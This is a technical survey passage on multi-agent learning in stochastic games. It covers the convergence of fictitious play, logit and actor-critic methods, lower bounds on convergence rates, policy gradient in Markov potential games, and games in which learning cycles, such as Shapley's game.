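The proofs bound the total change over stretches of any length, because drops that tend to zero can still add up. If a drop of 1/k were possible in every round k, the payoff could fall by 1 between rounds 100 and 272, recover, and fall by 1 again between rounds 1,000 and 2,718. *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* states the condition for the players' tables: for any tolerance, there must be a round after which no stretch lowers an entry by more than that tolerance. Bounded entries that meet this condition converge.

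### A shared estimate

In the discrete procedure of Baudin and Laraki, the players best respond at the current state and update their beliefs there by averaging. They also update the value estimate of every state in every round:

u_s ← u_s + (α_n/σ_n)(F_s − u_s), with σ_n = α_1 + … + α_n.

The weights α_n must be positive, at most 1 and nonincreasing, and the steps α_n/σ_n must have an infinite sum. If every α_n is 1, the steps are 1/n, so values and beliefs move at comparable speeds. With α_n = 1/n, the values move about ten times more slowly by round 10,000.

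One proof for identical-interest games shows that beliefs almost surely approach the set of stationary equilibria. It requires the game to be ergodic, meaning that for some fixed T, the game can get from any state to any other in T rounds whatever the players do. A second version of the learning procedure updates beliefs in all states at once and does not need this condition. It is a way to compute equilibria but does not describe actual play, in which players see actions only at the current state.

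Convergence of the values does not by itself imply that the limit is an equilibrium, because the players might keep finding profitable deviations that raise F_s by less and less. To exclude this, Baudin and Laraki sum the increases in F_s. When the game visits s in round n, F_s increases by about 1/n times the players' combined gain from best responding. Because F_s is bounded and its decreases have a finite sum, its increases also have a finite sum.

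If the gain kept returning to some positive level, it would stay near that level each time for a number of rounds proportional to n, because beliefs move by only about 1/n per round. By ergodicity, the game would spend at least a fixed share of those rounds in s, so F_s would rise by at least a fixed amount each time. That can happen only finitely often, so the gain must converge to zero.

The argument limits how far the estimates can still fall, but not how long they can keep rising. Baudin and Laraki know of no bound on the convergence rate for identical interests, even in one-state games.

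The players share an estimate only if they start with the same one. Baudin and Laraki also prove convergence without this assumption, provided that all players use the same update. The players then evaluate the same beliefs, so the difference between two players' estimates at s moves towards γ times the average difference at the next states, and shrinks to zero. The published version of Baudin and Laraki's paper allows each player's payoff to differ from the common payoff by a constant. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player who receives an extra 1 every round ends up with estimates that are 10 higher in every state, which doesn't affect the choice of action.

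One awkward feature remains. To calculate F_s, each player needs a belief about their own behaviour.

### Separate estimates and a single controller

*Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* uses a separate value table for each player, as in two-timescale fictitious play for zero-sum games. Each player values a state as if they will best respond there, so partners with different beliefs can disagree about its value.

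Suppose that at state S the stage payoffs are 0 and the discount factor is ½. If the players' actions match, the game moves to state X, and otherwise it moves to state Y. At both X and Y, each player receives 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and nothing after that matters. In past visits to X, the column player has always chosen Left while the row player has chosen Top and Bottom equally often. The row player therefore expects 1 at X, and the column player expects ½. At Y the histories are reversed, so the row player expects ½ and the column player 1. The stage game at S is then:

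| Stage game at S (row, column) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | ½, ¼ | ¼, ½ |
| **Bottom** | ¼, ½ | ½, ¼ |

The row player wants to match and the column player wants to avoid matching, so they are temporarily playing matching pennies even though their stage payoffs are identical. A best response by one lowers the other's expected payoff, so the argument that estimates almost never fall no longer applies.

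The single-controller assumption prevents this. If only the row player decides between X and Y, the rewriting used in the theorem for turn-based controllers shows that the stage game is strategically equivalent to one in which both players receive the row player's payoff. The column player's best response then also raises the row player's expected payoff.

The proof follows the controller's table through all states and shows that every player's best response raises the controller's expected payoff, up to errors of order α_k², where α_k is the step size for beliefs. The one-sided bound then applies to the controller's estimates. The controller must be the same player in every state because another controller might choose a transition with a high estimated value in their own table but a low one in the table the proof follows. The epoch algorithm allows the controller to vary because the values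 for later rounds have already converged when the proof reaches an earlier round.

With identical interests, the squared belief step sizes must have a finite sum to control the errors from simultaneous moves. The same rule does not need this condition in zero-sum games. With identical interests, however, the beliefs and tables may use equal step sizes instead of two timescales. The players update every state in every round, so the rule is closer to a computation than to actual play.

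Under these conditions, the tables converge. Convergence of the beliefs requires the further assumption that the limiting stage game at each state has at most countably many equilibria. By the general theory of best-response dynamics, beliefs approach a connected set of equilibria with the same payoff. A connected set with countably many points has only one point, so under this assumption the beliefs converge to a single equilibrium. The assumption fails if, for example, a player has two actions with identical payoffs in every cell. Beliefs may then keep drifting, as they can in a zero-sum game whose payoffs are all zero.

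### Players who see only their own payoffs

The actor-dual-critic method of Donmez and colleagues (2026) needs neither a shared estimate nor a single controller, and the players do not observe one another's actions. Each player i keeps three sets of numbers and updates them after every round:

1. The fast critic q_i(s, a_i) estimates what each of the player's own actions earns, with the same kind of update as in decentralised Q-learning.
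2. The actor π_i(s) is the player's strategy. In every state, it moves towards a reply that puts probability 1 − ε on the best action according to q_i and spreads the remaining ε evenly over all actions.
3. The slow critic v_i(s) estimates the value of each state. It moves towards the expected value of q_i when the player follows π_i.

In round k, the fast critic, actor and slow critic use step sizes of (k + 1) raised to the powers −ρ_λ, −ρ_α and −1, respectively. For identical interests, the exponents must satisfy ½ < ρ_λ < ρ_α < 1, ρ_α ≥ 1.5ρ_λ and ρ_λ + ρ_α > 1.5. The choice of ρ_λ = 0.60 and ρ_α = 0.95 meets these conditions. After a million rounds, the fast critic's step size is then about 125 times the actor's, but the actor's is only twice the slow critic's.

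The method does not need a single controller because each player's slow critic evaluates the strategy that the player is following rather than a best response. All the critics therefore estimate the payoff from the same strategy profile. Apart from tracking errors, the difference between two players' estimates at state s moves towards γ times the average difference at the next states, as in Baudin and Laraki's result for different starting estimates.

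The disagreement must vanish fast enough for its effects on the values to have a finite sum. With slow-critic steps of 1/(k + 1), the recursion of Donmez and colleagues shrinks an existing disagreement only like k^(−(1−γ)), or k^(−0.1) for a discount factor of 0.9, not like 1/k as they state. The rest of their proof still works if ρ_α is greater than γ, a condition that the theorem should include. Such a ρ_α exists for every discount factor, since ρ_α can be any number below 1.

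Exploring with a fixed probability also helps the proof, because moving towards the reply in step 2 then never lowers the expected payoff under q_i. The actor always gives each of a player's n actions a probability of at least ε/n, and the reply has the highest expected payoff of all strategies that do so. Moving towards a smoothed best response can lower the expected payoff. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the temperature is 1, the logit rule chooses the better one with probability 0.73. A player who already chooses it with probability 0.9 would do worse by moving towards that reply.

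The main restriction is that, under every action profile, play must have a positive probability of moving from each state to every state, including itself, in one step. This excludes Raghavan's two-state example, the example with states Z and C, and any game in which a move leads to a particular state with certainty. Donmez and colleagues note that weaker conditions suffice in zero-sum games but would make the identical-interest proof harder.

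Under these assumptions, the most that any player could gain by deviating is eventually at most

2ε × M/(1 − γ)²,

where M is the largest absolute payoff. The bound comes from the cost of exploring. Replacing a share ε of a player's choices changes the expected payoff in a round by at most 2εM. It also changes the distribution of the next state, which can cost a further γ × 2εM/(1 − γ). Together these make 2εM/(1 − γ), and the loss can recur in every later round, which brings in the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

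With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and payoffs of at most 1, the bound is 2, and the total discounted payoff is at most 10. If the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, subtracting ½ from each leaves the players' incentives unchanged and reduces the bound to 1. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 with the original formula requires ε = 0.0005. A player with three actions would then try each inferior action about once every 6,000 visits to a state.

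### Which equilibrium the players reach

None of these theorems guarantees that the players reach a good equilibrium. If the payoff at Top and Left in the first table were 100 instead of 2 and both players began with their second actions, each would believe that the other will always choose the second action. Fictitious play would then keep them at Bottom and Right, where they earn 1 a round instead of 100.

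In a stochastic game, a mistake of this kind can spread to other states. Suppose that at an earlier state the players can either take a payoff of 2 and end play or move to this game, with a discount factor of ½. If they value the game at 1, moving there is worth only ½, so they take the 2 and no longer visit the state where they might have learned to do better.

Methods that aim for the best team outcome use log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993. At each visit to a state, one randomly chosen player revises their action by the logit rule, treating the others' latest actions at that state as fixed. Everyone else repeats their own latest action. In a common-payoff game with fixed payoffs Q(a), the long-run share of time spent at action profile a is

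exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all profiles b. This is the logit rule applied to the whole team's choice, so the best profile is the most frequent one at every temperature.

A low temperature makes the best profile more dominant but slows escape from a worse one. To leave Bottom and Right in the first table, one player must first switch to an action that yields a payoff of 0 instead of 1. About half the time, the other player then switches too, which brings them to Top and Left. Otherwise, the first player usually switches back.

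| Temperature | Long-run share of Top and Left | Average visits to get there from Bottom and Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | about 300 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | about 44,000 |
| 0.05 | over 99.999% | about 970 million |

Aiming for the best profile also restores the contraction. If every entry in a table changes by at most d, so does the largest entry. Updating each state's value to the largest entry in its stage game therefore shrinks errors by a factor of γ, as in a one-person planning problem. Of the three solutions in the first example (4, 2 and 4/3), only 4 is a fixed point of this update.

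In *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Unlu and Sayin, 2022), players keep their Q-tables fixed during each episode and follow log-linear learning in each state. They then update the value of each state and start a longer episode. If they set the value to the payoff from the most frequent action profile, their Q-tables almost surely converge exactly to those of the best joint strategy. If they use the average payoff, the error is at most τ log n/(1 − γ), where n is the number of action profiles, τ is the learning temperature and γ is the discount factor.

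For the one-state example at temperature 0.1, that bound is 0.28, compared with a true value of 4. The actual error is only about 0.0001, because the players spend little time away from Top and Left. The theorem requires episode lengths that grow without limit, for instance in proportion to the square of the episode number. It also requires that every transition have positive probability and that the players know the transition probabilities, observe everyone's actions, and share the timing of the episodes.

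The logit-Q dynamics of Donmez and colleagues (2023) relax several of these conditions. Players update their tables during play from the observed next state, so they do not need to know the transition probabilities. The tables must change more slowly than the frequencies of play, with step sizes such as 1/((c + 1) log(c + 1)) after c uses of an entry. However the players fix one action for each state, the game must be able to get from any state to any other, possibly over several rounds.

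If only one player revises at a time, using the most frequent profile again gives exact convergence, but choosing that player requires some coordination. If each player instead revises independently with a small probability δ, there is an additional error that vanishes as δ tends to zero. Unlu and Sayin warn that a smaller δ may also slow learning.

The exact result applies to the joint strategy that the players reconstruct from their most frequent actions. The players still choose actions by the logit rule at a fixed temperature, so they continue to make occasional mistakes. If they evaluate their average play instead, it loses at most (1 + γ)τ log n/(1 − γ)² compared with the best joint strategy. With temperature τ = 0.01, n = 4 action profiles and discount factor γ = 0.9, this bound is 2.6 out of a possible total of 10.

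When the stage payoffs only form a potential game and one player controls every transition, the "best" equilibrium is the one that is best for the controller. The other players may prefer a different equilibrium, because their payoffs can differ from the controller's by terms they cannot influence.

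## How long convergence takes

Almost sure convergence does not bound how long convergence takes. To bound the time, a theorem has to bound the Nash gap after a given number of rounds. The Nash gap is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone.

Much of what is known about slow learning comes from one-state games, which are a special case of stochastic games. In a one-state game, if future payoffs don't count and beliefs are running averages, two-timescale fictitious play reduces to Brown's original procedure, so it can be as slow.

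### Slow fictitious play in zero-sum games

Robinson's proof implies that the gap in an m-by-n zero-sum game shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every game. Daskalakis and Pan found a slower rate of t^(−1/n) in the game with 1s on the diagonal, but their result depends on the players breaking ties in a particular, changing way.

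In the three-strategy version of their construction, suppose the row player has used all three strategies equally often, while the column player has used strategy 3 most. The row player, who wants to match, repeats strategy 3. The column player wants to avoid a match and alternates between 1 and 2 until their own three counts are level. The row player is now indifferent, and both players break their ties towards strategies 1 and 2. They then play a slow run of the two-strategy game until the row player's counts are level again. Each cycle adds that run's cumulative gap to the total. The four-strategy game contains runs of the three-strategy game in the same way, and so on for larger games. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that the rate in these games is t^(−1/2) if each player instead ranks the strategies once and breaks every tie by that ranking.

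That left open whether Karlin was right about games without ties. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) showed that he was not, using a game with ten actions per player and no ties after the first round. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and both players use the tenth only once, at the start. Fictitious play converges at t^(−1/2) on rock-paper-scissors alone. In Wang's game, play stays in one copy for a long stretch and then moves to the next, and the payoffs between copies undo the progress made in the others. After k stretches, the cumulative gap is of order k² and the number of rounds is of order k³, so the gap per round is of order 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

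Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, turned this into a recursion. For every k ≥ 2 they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks at exactly the rate t^(−1/k), again with no ties after a prescribed first action. They checked the proof by computer. With 76 actions the rate is t^(−1/8), so reducing the gap tenfold takes a hundred million times as many rounds. Hence no single rate t^(−c) with c > 0 bounds the gap for fictitious play in all zero-sum games. In this family the exponent falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of actions. It remains open whether it can fall as fast as 1/n with fixed tie-breaking.

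### Slow fictitious play with identical interests

Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, found a simpler obstacle when players share a payoff. Their four-action game gives both players the number in the chosen cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
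| **Row 3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Row 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is the cell worth 7. If the players start at the cell worth 1, they spiral inwards through the cells worth 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. At each step, one player switches to an action that earns 1 more per round than the old one. But the old action has a lead from earlier rounds, while the new one has usually earned nothing, so the player switches only once the extra 1 per round has made up the lead. The switches come in rounds 2, 4, 11, 38, 174 and 990.

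Larger versions add more layers to the spiral. With six actions and the same rule, the players first reach the best cell in round 4,577,014. With eight actions, they need more than 100 billion rounds. For n actions, the number of rounds grows at least like 4^n × ((n/2 − 2)!)^4, whatever the tie-breaking rule. A random opening lands on the bad starting cell with probability 1/n², so the expected number of rounds is also super-exponential in n.

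However, the theorem concerns very accurate equilibria. Its proof uses tolerances no larger than 1/(56n³)², about 7 × 10⁻⁹ for six actions. Just before the players of the six-action game reach the cell worth 11, they earn 10 per round, and neither could gain more than about 0.1 by deviating from the pair of average strategies. An observer who accepted an error of 1 per cent would therefore already have judged that play had converged.

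Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, prove an exponential lower bound at coarser tolerances, which shrink only polynomially in the number of actions. The bound covers rules that smooth the response to cumulative payoffs, including the logit rule, with a learning rate of 1/t^α for 0 ≤ α < 1. It does not cover smoothed fictitious play at a fixed temperature τ, which responds to average payoffs and so corresponds to a learning rate of 1/(τt), the case α = 1. They also show that with n players who have two actions each, ordinary fictitious play can take a doubly exponential number of rounds, about 2^(2^n) to leading order in the exponent.

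### Rates for players who see only their own payoffs

The method of Chen and colleagues for zero-sum games, called doubly smoothed best-response dynamics, needs no observation of the opponent. When there is one state, a player keeps a strategy π and an estimate q(a) of what each of their own actions earns. Every round, the player

1. moves π a step of size β towards the logit response to q;
2. draws an action from π;
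3. moves the estimate for that action a step of size α towards the payoff received.

The two kinds of smoothing are the gradual change of strategy and the randomised reply that the strategy moves towards. The ratio β/α is a small constant, so learning runs on a single timescale. With steps proportional to 1/k in round k, the expected Nash gap after K rounds is at most C/K + 2τ log n, where C is a constant and n is the larger of the two action counts. Reducing the expected gap to 2τ log n + ε takes on the order of 1/ε rounds.

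With several states, the method has two loops. In the inner loop, each player keeps their estimates of the states' values fixed and runs the one-state rule at every state for K rounds, using the payoff plus γ times the next state's estimated value as the payoff received. In the outer loop, each player replaces their estimate of each state's value with the expected value of q under their current strategy there, which approximates one pass of Shapley's update. Both players then reset q and π and start the next inner loop from the game's current state. They update their value estimates in the same rounds, so they share a clock, as in the epoch algorithm.

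Each pass of the outer loop multiplies its error by about (1 + γ)/2, so at γ = 0.9 a tenfold reduction takes about 45 passes. The inner loop's error shrinks as K^(−1/2), so the total number of rounds is of order 1/ε², up to logarithms. Chen and colleagues attribute the slower convergence than in the one-state case to the mismatch between the players' separate value estimates.

### The coupled-drift proof

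The proof follows four errors at once: the error in the values, the mismatch between the players' values, the players' distance from smoothed best responses, and the error in q. Each would shrink by itself, but the others feed it. For the inner loop, if L_π is the distance from best responses, L_q the squared error in q, and M the mismatch, the bounds have the form

L_π ← (1 − c₁β) L_π + c₂ (β² + β L_q + β M²),

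L_q ← (1 − c₃α) L_q + c₄ (α² + β L_π).

A crude way to separate them is to replace L_π in the second line with its largest possible value. But then L_q stops shrinking at a level proportional to β/α, which can be removed only by letting that ratio tend to zero, and this slows learning. Chen and colleagues instead put the crude bound back into the inequalities to obtain a tighter one. A constant ratio is enough because L_q shrinks at a rate set by α, while L_π adds to it only at a rate set by β. If β is small enough relative to α, a suitable weighted sum of the two therefore falls.

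The players must also keep exploring. Chen and colleagues assume only that some pair of strategies makes the game visit all states, with no fixed period. The smoothed strategies that the players use then have the same property.

### What the smoothing bias hides

The term 2τ log n is the error from targeting a Nash distribution instead of an equilibrium. With several states, it becomes a constant times τ log n/(1 − γ)². More data does not reduce this error, so a player must lower the temperature τ to shrink it.

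Lowering the temperature τ can greatly slow convergence, because the constants in front of 1/ε² depend on it. The permitted ratio β/α shrinks with the cube of the smallest probability the logit rule can give an action, along with other factors. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, estimated discounted totals can differ by 20, and at τ = 0.1 the smallest probability is about e^(−200), or 10^(−87). The 1/ε² figure therefore describes the approach to a fixed, biased target, not the time needed to reach equilibrium.

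*Last-iterate Convergence Of Payoff-based Independent Learning In Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang, Mazumdar and co-authors, 2024) bounds how long it takes to reach an equilibrium. A comparison in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) puts the rate at t^(−1/8). This is a last-iterate guarantee, so it applies to the strategies the players end up using, not to an average of past ones. Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues had reached the same exponent in 2021 under different conditions. Yang Cai and colleagues (2023) obtained a rate slightly worse than t^(−1/9), but their guarantee holds for all rounds of a single run simultaneously.

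Zhang improves this to t^(−1/4), also for every round. The method replaces the entropy term in the logit rule with a logarithmic barrier, so the probability of an inferior action falls roughly in proportion to the temperature instead of exponentially in its inverse. It also keeps two sets of value estimates. A fast moving average tracks each state's value, while the values that define the stage games change by small capped amounts, and only after the players have visited every state again. When the two sets disagree, the temperature falls more slowly. Both players can compute a common payoff from their own and start from the same estimates, so their values always agree, which avoids the mismatch that slows the method of Chen and colleagues.

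The theorem requires that, under every pair of stationary strategies, the expected time to get from any state to any other be at most some number L, which excludes Raghavan's two-state example. The bound on the gap is proportional to (A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4)/(1 − γ)^(9/4), where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. With two actions each, L = 10, γ = 0.9, and the remaining constant and the logarithms set to 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ rounds.

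There is little room to improve the exponent. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved that in one-state zero-sum games, players who see only their own payoffs cannot make the root-mean-square error of their current strategies shrink faster than t^(−1/4), although averages of past strategies can reach t^(−1/2). In some two-by-two games, one player's equilibrium strategy makes the other's two actions equally good. As the first player approaches that strategy, the difference between the two actions' payoffs shrinks, so the second player has less to learn from. The faster one-state rate of Chen and colleagues does not contradict this, because it is for convergence to a Nash distribution, not a Nash equilibrium.

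### Policy gradient and Markov potential games

A policy-gradient learner shifts its action probabilities in each state in the direction that most increases its own expected total payoff. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved that two such learners converge within a number of episodes polynomial in 1/ε in zero-sum stochastic games, provided one learns much more slowly than the other. The guarantee covers the slower player's strategies, averaged over the run. Chen and colleagues object that opponents need some implicit coordination to decide which of them will learn slowly.

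Symmetric step sizes suffice for convergence in Markov potential games. A stochastic game is a Markov potential game if, for each starting state, there is a function Φ of the stationary strategy profile such that when one player alone changes strategy, that player's expected discounted payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. Identical-interest games with a common discount factor are an example, with the shared payoff as Φ. In any Markov potential game, each player's payoff gradient with respect to their own strategy is the same as that of Φ, so when all players take small gradient steps together, they are doing gradient ascent on Φ.

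*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos et al., 2021) shows that, with exact gradients, the players reach an ε-equilibrium at some point within on the order of 1/ε² steps. When the gradients are estimated from play, the bound is on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples. Ding and colleagues (2022) also obtained 1/ε² steps, with no explicit dependence on the number of states, and 1/ε⁵ samples. These bounds are polynomial in the number of actions, whereas fictitious play can take super-exponentially long in a one-state game of the same class. Rates for the final strategies are harder to prove, and *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025), which lets the environment react to the players' strategies, proves one only for a special subclass.

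Having a potential game at every state is not enough to make a Markov potential game. Suppose that at state A the row player can wait, which keeps the game at A, or continue to state B. At B the column player sends the game to W or to L. W pays the row player 1 and costs the column player 1, L does the reverse, and both lead back to A. No action affects the stage payoffs at any state, so each state is trivially a potential game. Now let the players change strategies one at a time, starting with the row player waiting and the column player choosing W:

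| Change | Gain to the player who changes |
|---|---|
| Row player switches to continuing | 1 |
| Column player switches to L | 2 |
| Row player switches back to waiting | 1 |
| Column player switches back to W | 0 |

Discounting multiplies all four gains by the same factor. The players end where they started, so Φ would return to its original value and the gains would add to 0, but they add to 4. The potential fails because future payoffs depend on both players' strategies, and stage payoffs do not include this dependence.

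### The epoch algorithm

This last game is zero-sum at every state, and a single player controls the transitions from each state, so Sayin's theorem for turn-based controllers covers it. But that theorem gives no rate, and none of the bounds above gives one for this game. The results for zero-sum games require the two players to have opposite values for each state, and the policy-gradient results require a potential for the whole game.

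The lower bounds do not directly apply to the epoch algorithm either, because it smooths its responses and starts from uniform beliefs. In the four-action spiral game at a low temperature, players with uniform beliefs immediately play Row 2 and Column 2, and they reach the cell worth 7 on the next visit.

The length of the epochs limits how fast beliefs can converge. Players reach the last round of an epoch only about √(2T) times in T rounds, so even if learning is otherwise perfect, their beliefs about mixed limiting strategies have errors of at least order T^(−1/4). Proving a matching upper bound would require a convergence rate for smoothed fictitious play at identical-interest states and a bound on how errors grow as they pass from each round to the one before.

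## Games in which learning cycles

Sayin's theorem for turn-based controllers allows zero-sum payoffs at one state and shared payoffs at another. If two players control a transition jointly, mixing these two kinds of state can produce any two-player game one round before the end of an epoch, including Shapley's game, in which beliefs cycle.

### Splitting a game into two parts

Let X be the table of the row player's payoffs in a two-player game and Y the table of the column player's. Define

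W = (X − Y)/2 and S = (X + Y)/2.

Let X and Y be the payoff matrices of the row and column players, and let S = (X + Y)/2 and W = (X − Y)/2. Then X = S + W and Y = S − W, so every two-player game is the sum of a common-payoff game, in which both players receive S, and a zero-sum game, in which the row player receives W and the column player −W. Smoothed fictitious play converges in the common-payoff game and in the zero-sum game, but not always in their sum.

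In a stochastic game, the two parts can come from payoffs at different times. W comes from the stage payoffs at a state Z, and S comes from future payoffs if the players' joint action determines the probability of reaching a state that is good for both. Suppose that after action profile a, the game moves with probability p(a) to a state C, where both players receive K whatever they do, and otherwise to a state D, where both receive 0. One round before the end of an epoch, the future term at Z is γKp(a) for each player.

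For any S, let s be its smallest entry. Choose K > 0 so that γK is at least the difference between the largest and smallest entries, and set p(a) = (S(a) − s)/(γK), which lies between 0 and 1. The stage game at Z then gives the row player X(a) − s and the column player Y(a) − s, which are the original payoffs less a constant.

If only one player controls the transitions at Z, the future term can depend only on that player's action, so the rewriting in Sayin's proof removes it. Joint control is also harmless if every state is zero-sum and the players share a discount factor, because the future terms then cancel. If the discount factors differ, the terms need not cancel. Access to a loan between a patient and an impatient player, which benefits both, can then have the same role as state C even if every state is zero-sum.

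### An example that turns into Shapley's game

The following example was constructed for this report. It has two states, and both players have a discount factor of ½. State D is unnecessary because staying at Z is worth 0.

| State Z (row, column) | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | ½, −½; go to C | −½, ½; go to C | 0, 0; stay |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0; stay | ½, −½; go to C | −½, ½; go to C |
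| **Row 3** | −½, ½; go to C | 0, 0; stay | ½, −½; go to C |

At C, both players receive 1 whatever they do, and the game returns to Z. The stage payoffs are zero-sum at Z and identical-interest at C, as the theorem requires. Only the assumption about control fails, because neither player's action alone determines whether the game moves to C.

In the last round of an epoch, the players at C receive 1 each. At Z they play a version of rock-paper-scissors, and smoothed fictitious play leads them to choose each action with probability ⅓ at any temperature, so each player's expected payoff is 0.

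One round earlier, each player at Z adds half the value of the next state. That is ½ × 1 = ½ if the game moves to C and ½ × 0 = 0 if it stays. At Row 1 and Column 1, the row player's payoff becomes ½ + ½ = 1 and the column player's becomes −½ + ½ = 0. At Row 1 and Column 2 the payoffs become 0 and 1, and at Row 1 and Column 3 they stay at 0. The other rows work the same way:

| Stage game at Z, one round before the end | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
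|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

This is Shapley's game. The change also shows up in the diagonal sums used earlier to recognise zero-sum games. For Rows 1 and 2 with Columns 1 and 2, the stage payoffs give sums of 1½ for the row player and −1½ for the column player. A future term that one player controls does not change these sums, but here the future term adds ½ to both, making them 2 and −1.

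At a temperature below 1/6, the only Nash distribution is unstable, so the beliefs about this round keep cycling, more and more slowly, and never converge. With belief steps of 1/(c + 1) and a temperature near zero, each cycle multiplies the number of visits by nearly 10. The number of epochs grows only like the square root of the number of rounds, so each cycle multiplies the number of rounds by nearly 100.

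The failure also affects earlier rounds. In equilibrium, Z with one round to come would be worth ⅓ to each player, but the estimates of this value swing between about 0.41 and 0.59. The players therefore update their tables for Z with two rounds to come toward values that keep changing, and the backward induction cannot continue.

### Why a higher temperature stops the cycle

The two parts of the game have separate effects on beliefs near the even mixture. Multiply the common part by a number c and the zero-sum part by a number w, so that c = w = 1 gives Shapley's game. Linearising the smoothed dynamics shows that small deviations in the least stable directions grow at the rate

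c/(6τ) − 1

and rotate at an angular speed proportional to w/τ.

The common part pushes beliefs outwards. When one player favours an action, some reply becomes more attractive to the other player, and that reply makes the favoured action more attractive in turn. With only the common part, this would end at an equilibrium such as Row 1 and Column 1. But in each such cell, the zero-sum part gives one of the players a reason to leave, so beliefs rotate instead of settling. Without the common part, the growth rate is −1 and the rotation dies out at every temperature.

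The −1 comes from averaging, which pulls beliefs towards the current responses. A higher temperature makes those responses less sensitive to beliefs, and above 1/6 beliefs converge to the even mixture, at least when they start near it.

*On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (Gao and Pavel, 2018) studies players who keep a discounted average of the payoff to each action and respond by the logit rule. In a two-player game, this learning process follows the same differential equation as smoothed fictitious play. The paper proves that the process converges to a Nash distribution from any starting point if the temperature exceeds a number μ. In a two-player game, μ depends only on X + Y, and hence only on the common part. For Shapley's game, μ is ½. The proof uses a bound on the steepness of the logit rule that is twice the true maximum, and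 correcting this lowers the sufficient temperature to ¼. Between 1/6 and ¼, the even mixture is locally stable, but this argument does not exclude a cycle farther from it.

In other games, a smoothed response with three actions and a temperature of ¼ can earn up to about 0.12 less per round than a best response. The loss is largest when the best action is worth about 0.37 more than each of the others.

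The difficulty also arises in the infinite game, which has a stationary equilibrium where both players mix evenly at Z. This equilibrium is worth ½ to each player at Z and 1¼ at C, so moving to C instead of staying adds ½ × (1¼ − ½) = ⅜ to both payoffs, and c = ¾. The equilibrium is therefore unstable at temperatures below ⅛ if the players keep one value per state and change it very slowly.

### Which cycles are stable

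Shapley's cycle persists when the payoffs change but keep the same order. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, explain this with the preference graph, which has one node for each pure strategy profile. An arrow leads from one profile to another if they differ only in one player's action and that player does at least as well in the second. They prove that a cycle with no arrows leading out of it is always stable under best-response dynamics and under the replicator dynamic, in which the probability of an action grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the player's average.

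In the table above, ties between zeros create arrows out of the cycle. These ties and arrows disappear if both players get slightly less than 0 in the three cells where they now get 0. The theorem then applies whatever the size of the other payoffs, provided that each player's ranking of the options stays the same.

Other cycles can be stable even though arrows lead out of them. For these, Biggar and Papadimitriou give a polynomial-time test based on the eigenvalues of a matrix. A cycle passes the test under best-response dynamics exactly when it passes under the replicator dynamic. In cycles of length four, such as the one in matching pennies, the averages still converge to equilibrium. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström proved that the averages cannot converge to equilibrium in longer cycles if the game has two players and a fully mixed equilibrium.

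James Jordan showed in 1993 that two actions per player are enough for a cycle of length six in a three-player game. In his game, player 1 wants to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1.

### A limit on uncoupled learning

A different learning rule may converge in Shapley's game or Jordan's. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no rule in a broad class can converge in every game. The rules have the form

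dx_i/dt = F_i(x; u_i),

where x is the current profile of strategies and u_i is player i's own payoff function. The class is exactly the following:

- Time is continuous and the rule is deterministic.
- The rule is stationary, so a player's movement depends on the current strategies and not on the date or on earlier play.
- The rule is uncoupled, so F_i does not depend on the other players' payoffs.
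- F_i is continuously differentiable.

Hart and Mas-Colell do not assume that players try to improve their payoffs. They consider families of games that each have a single equilibrium, and require the rule to reach it from every starting point. The equilibrium must also be a rest point where the linearised dynamics have only eigenvalues with negative real parts, so that small deviations shrink exponentially. They prove that, for some games, no rule of this class meets both requirements throughout any neighbourhood of the game's payoffs, however small.

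In the proof for Jordan's game, let x_i be the probability that player i chooses action A. Player i receives a_i for choosing A when the next player chooses B, 1 for choosing B when the next player chooses A, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, each player must make the previous player indifferent between A and B, so x_1 = a_3/(1 + a_3), and likewise for the others. If every a_i is 1, the equilibrium is (½, ½, ½).

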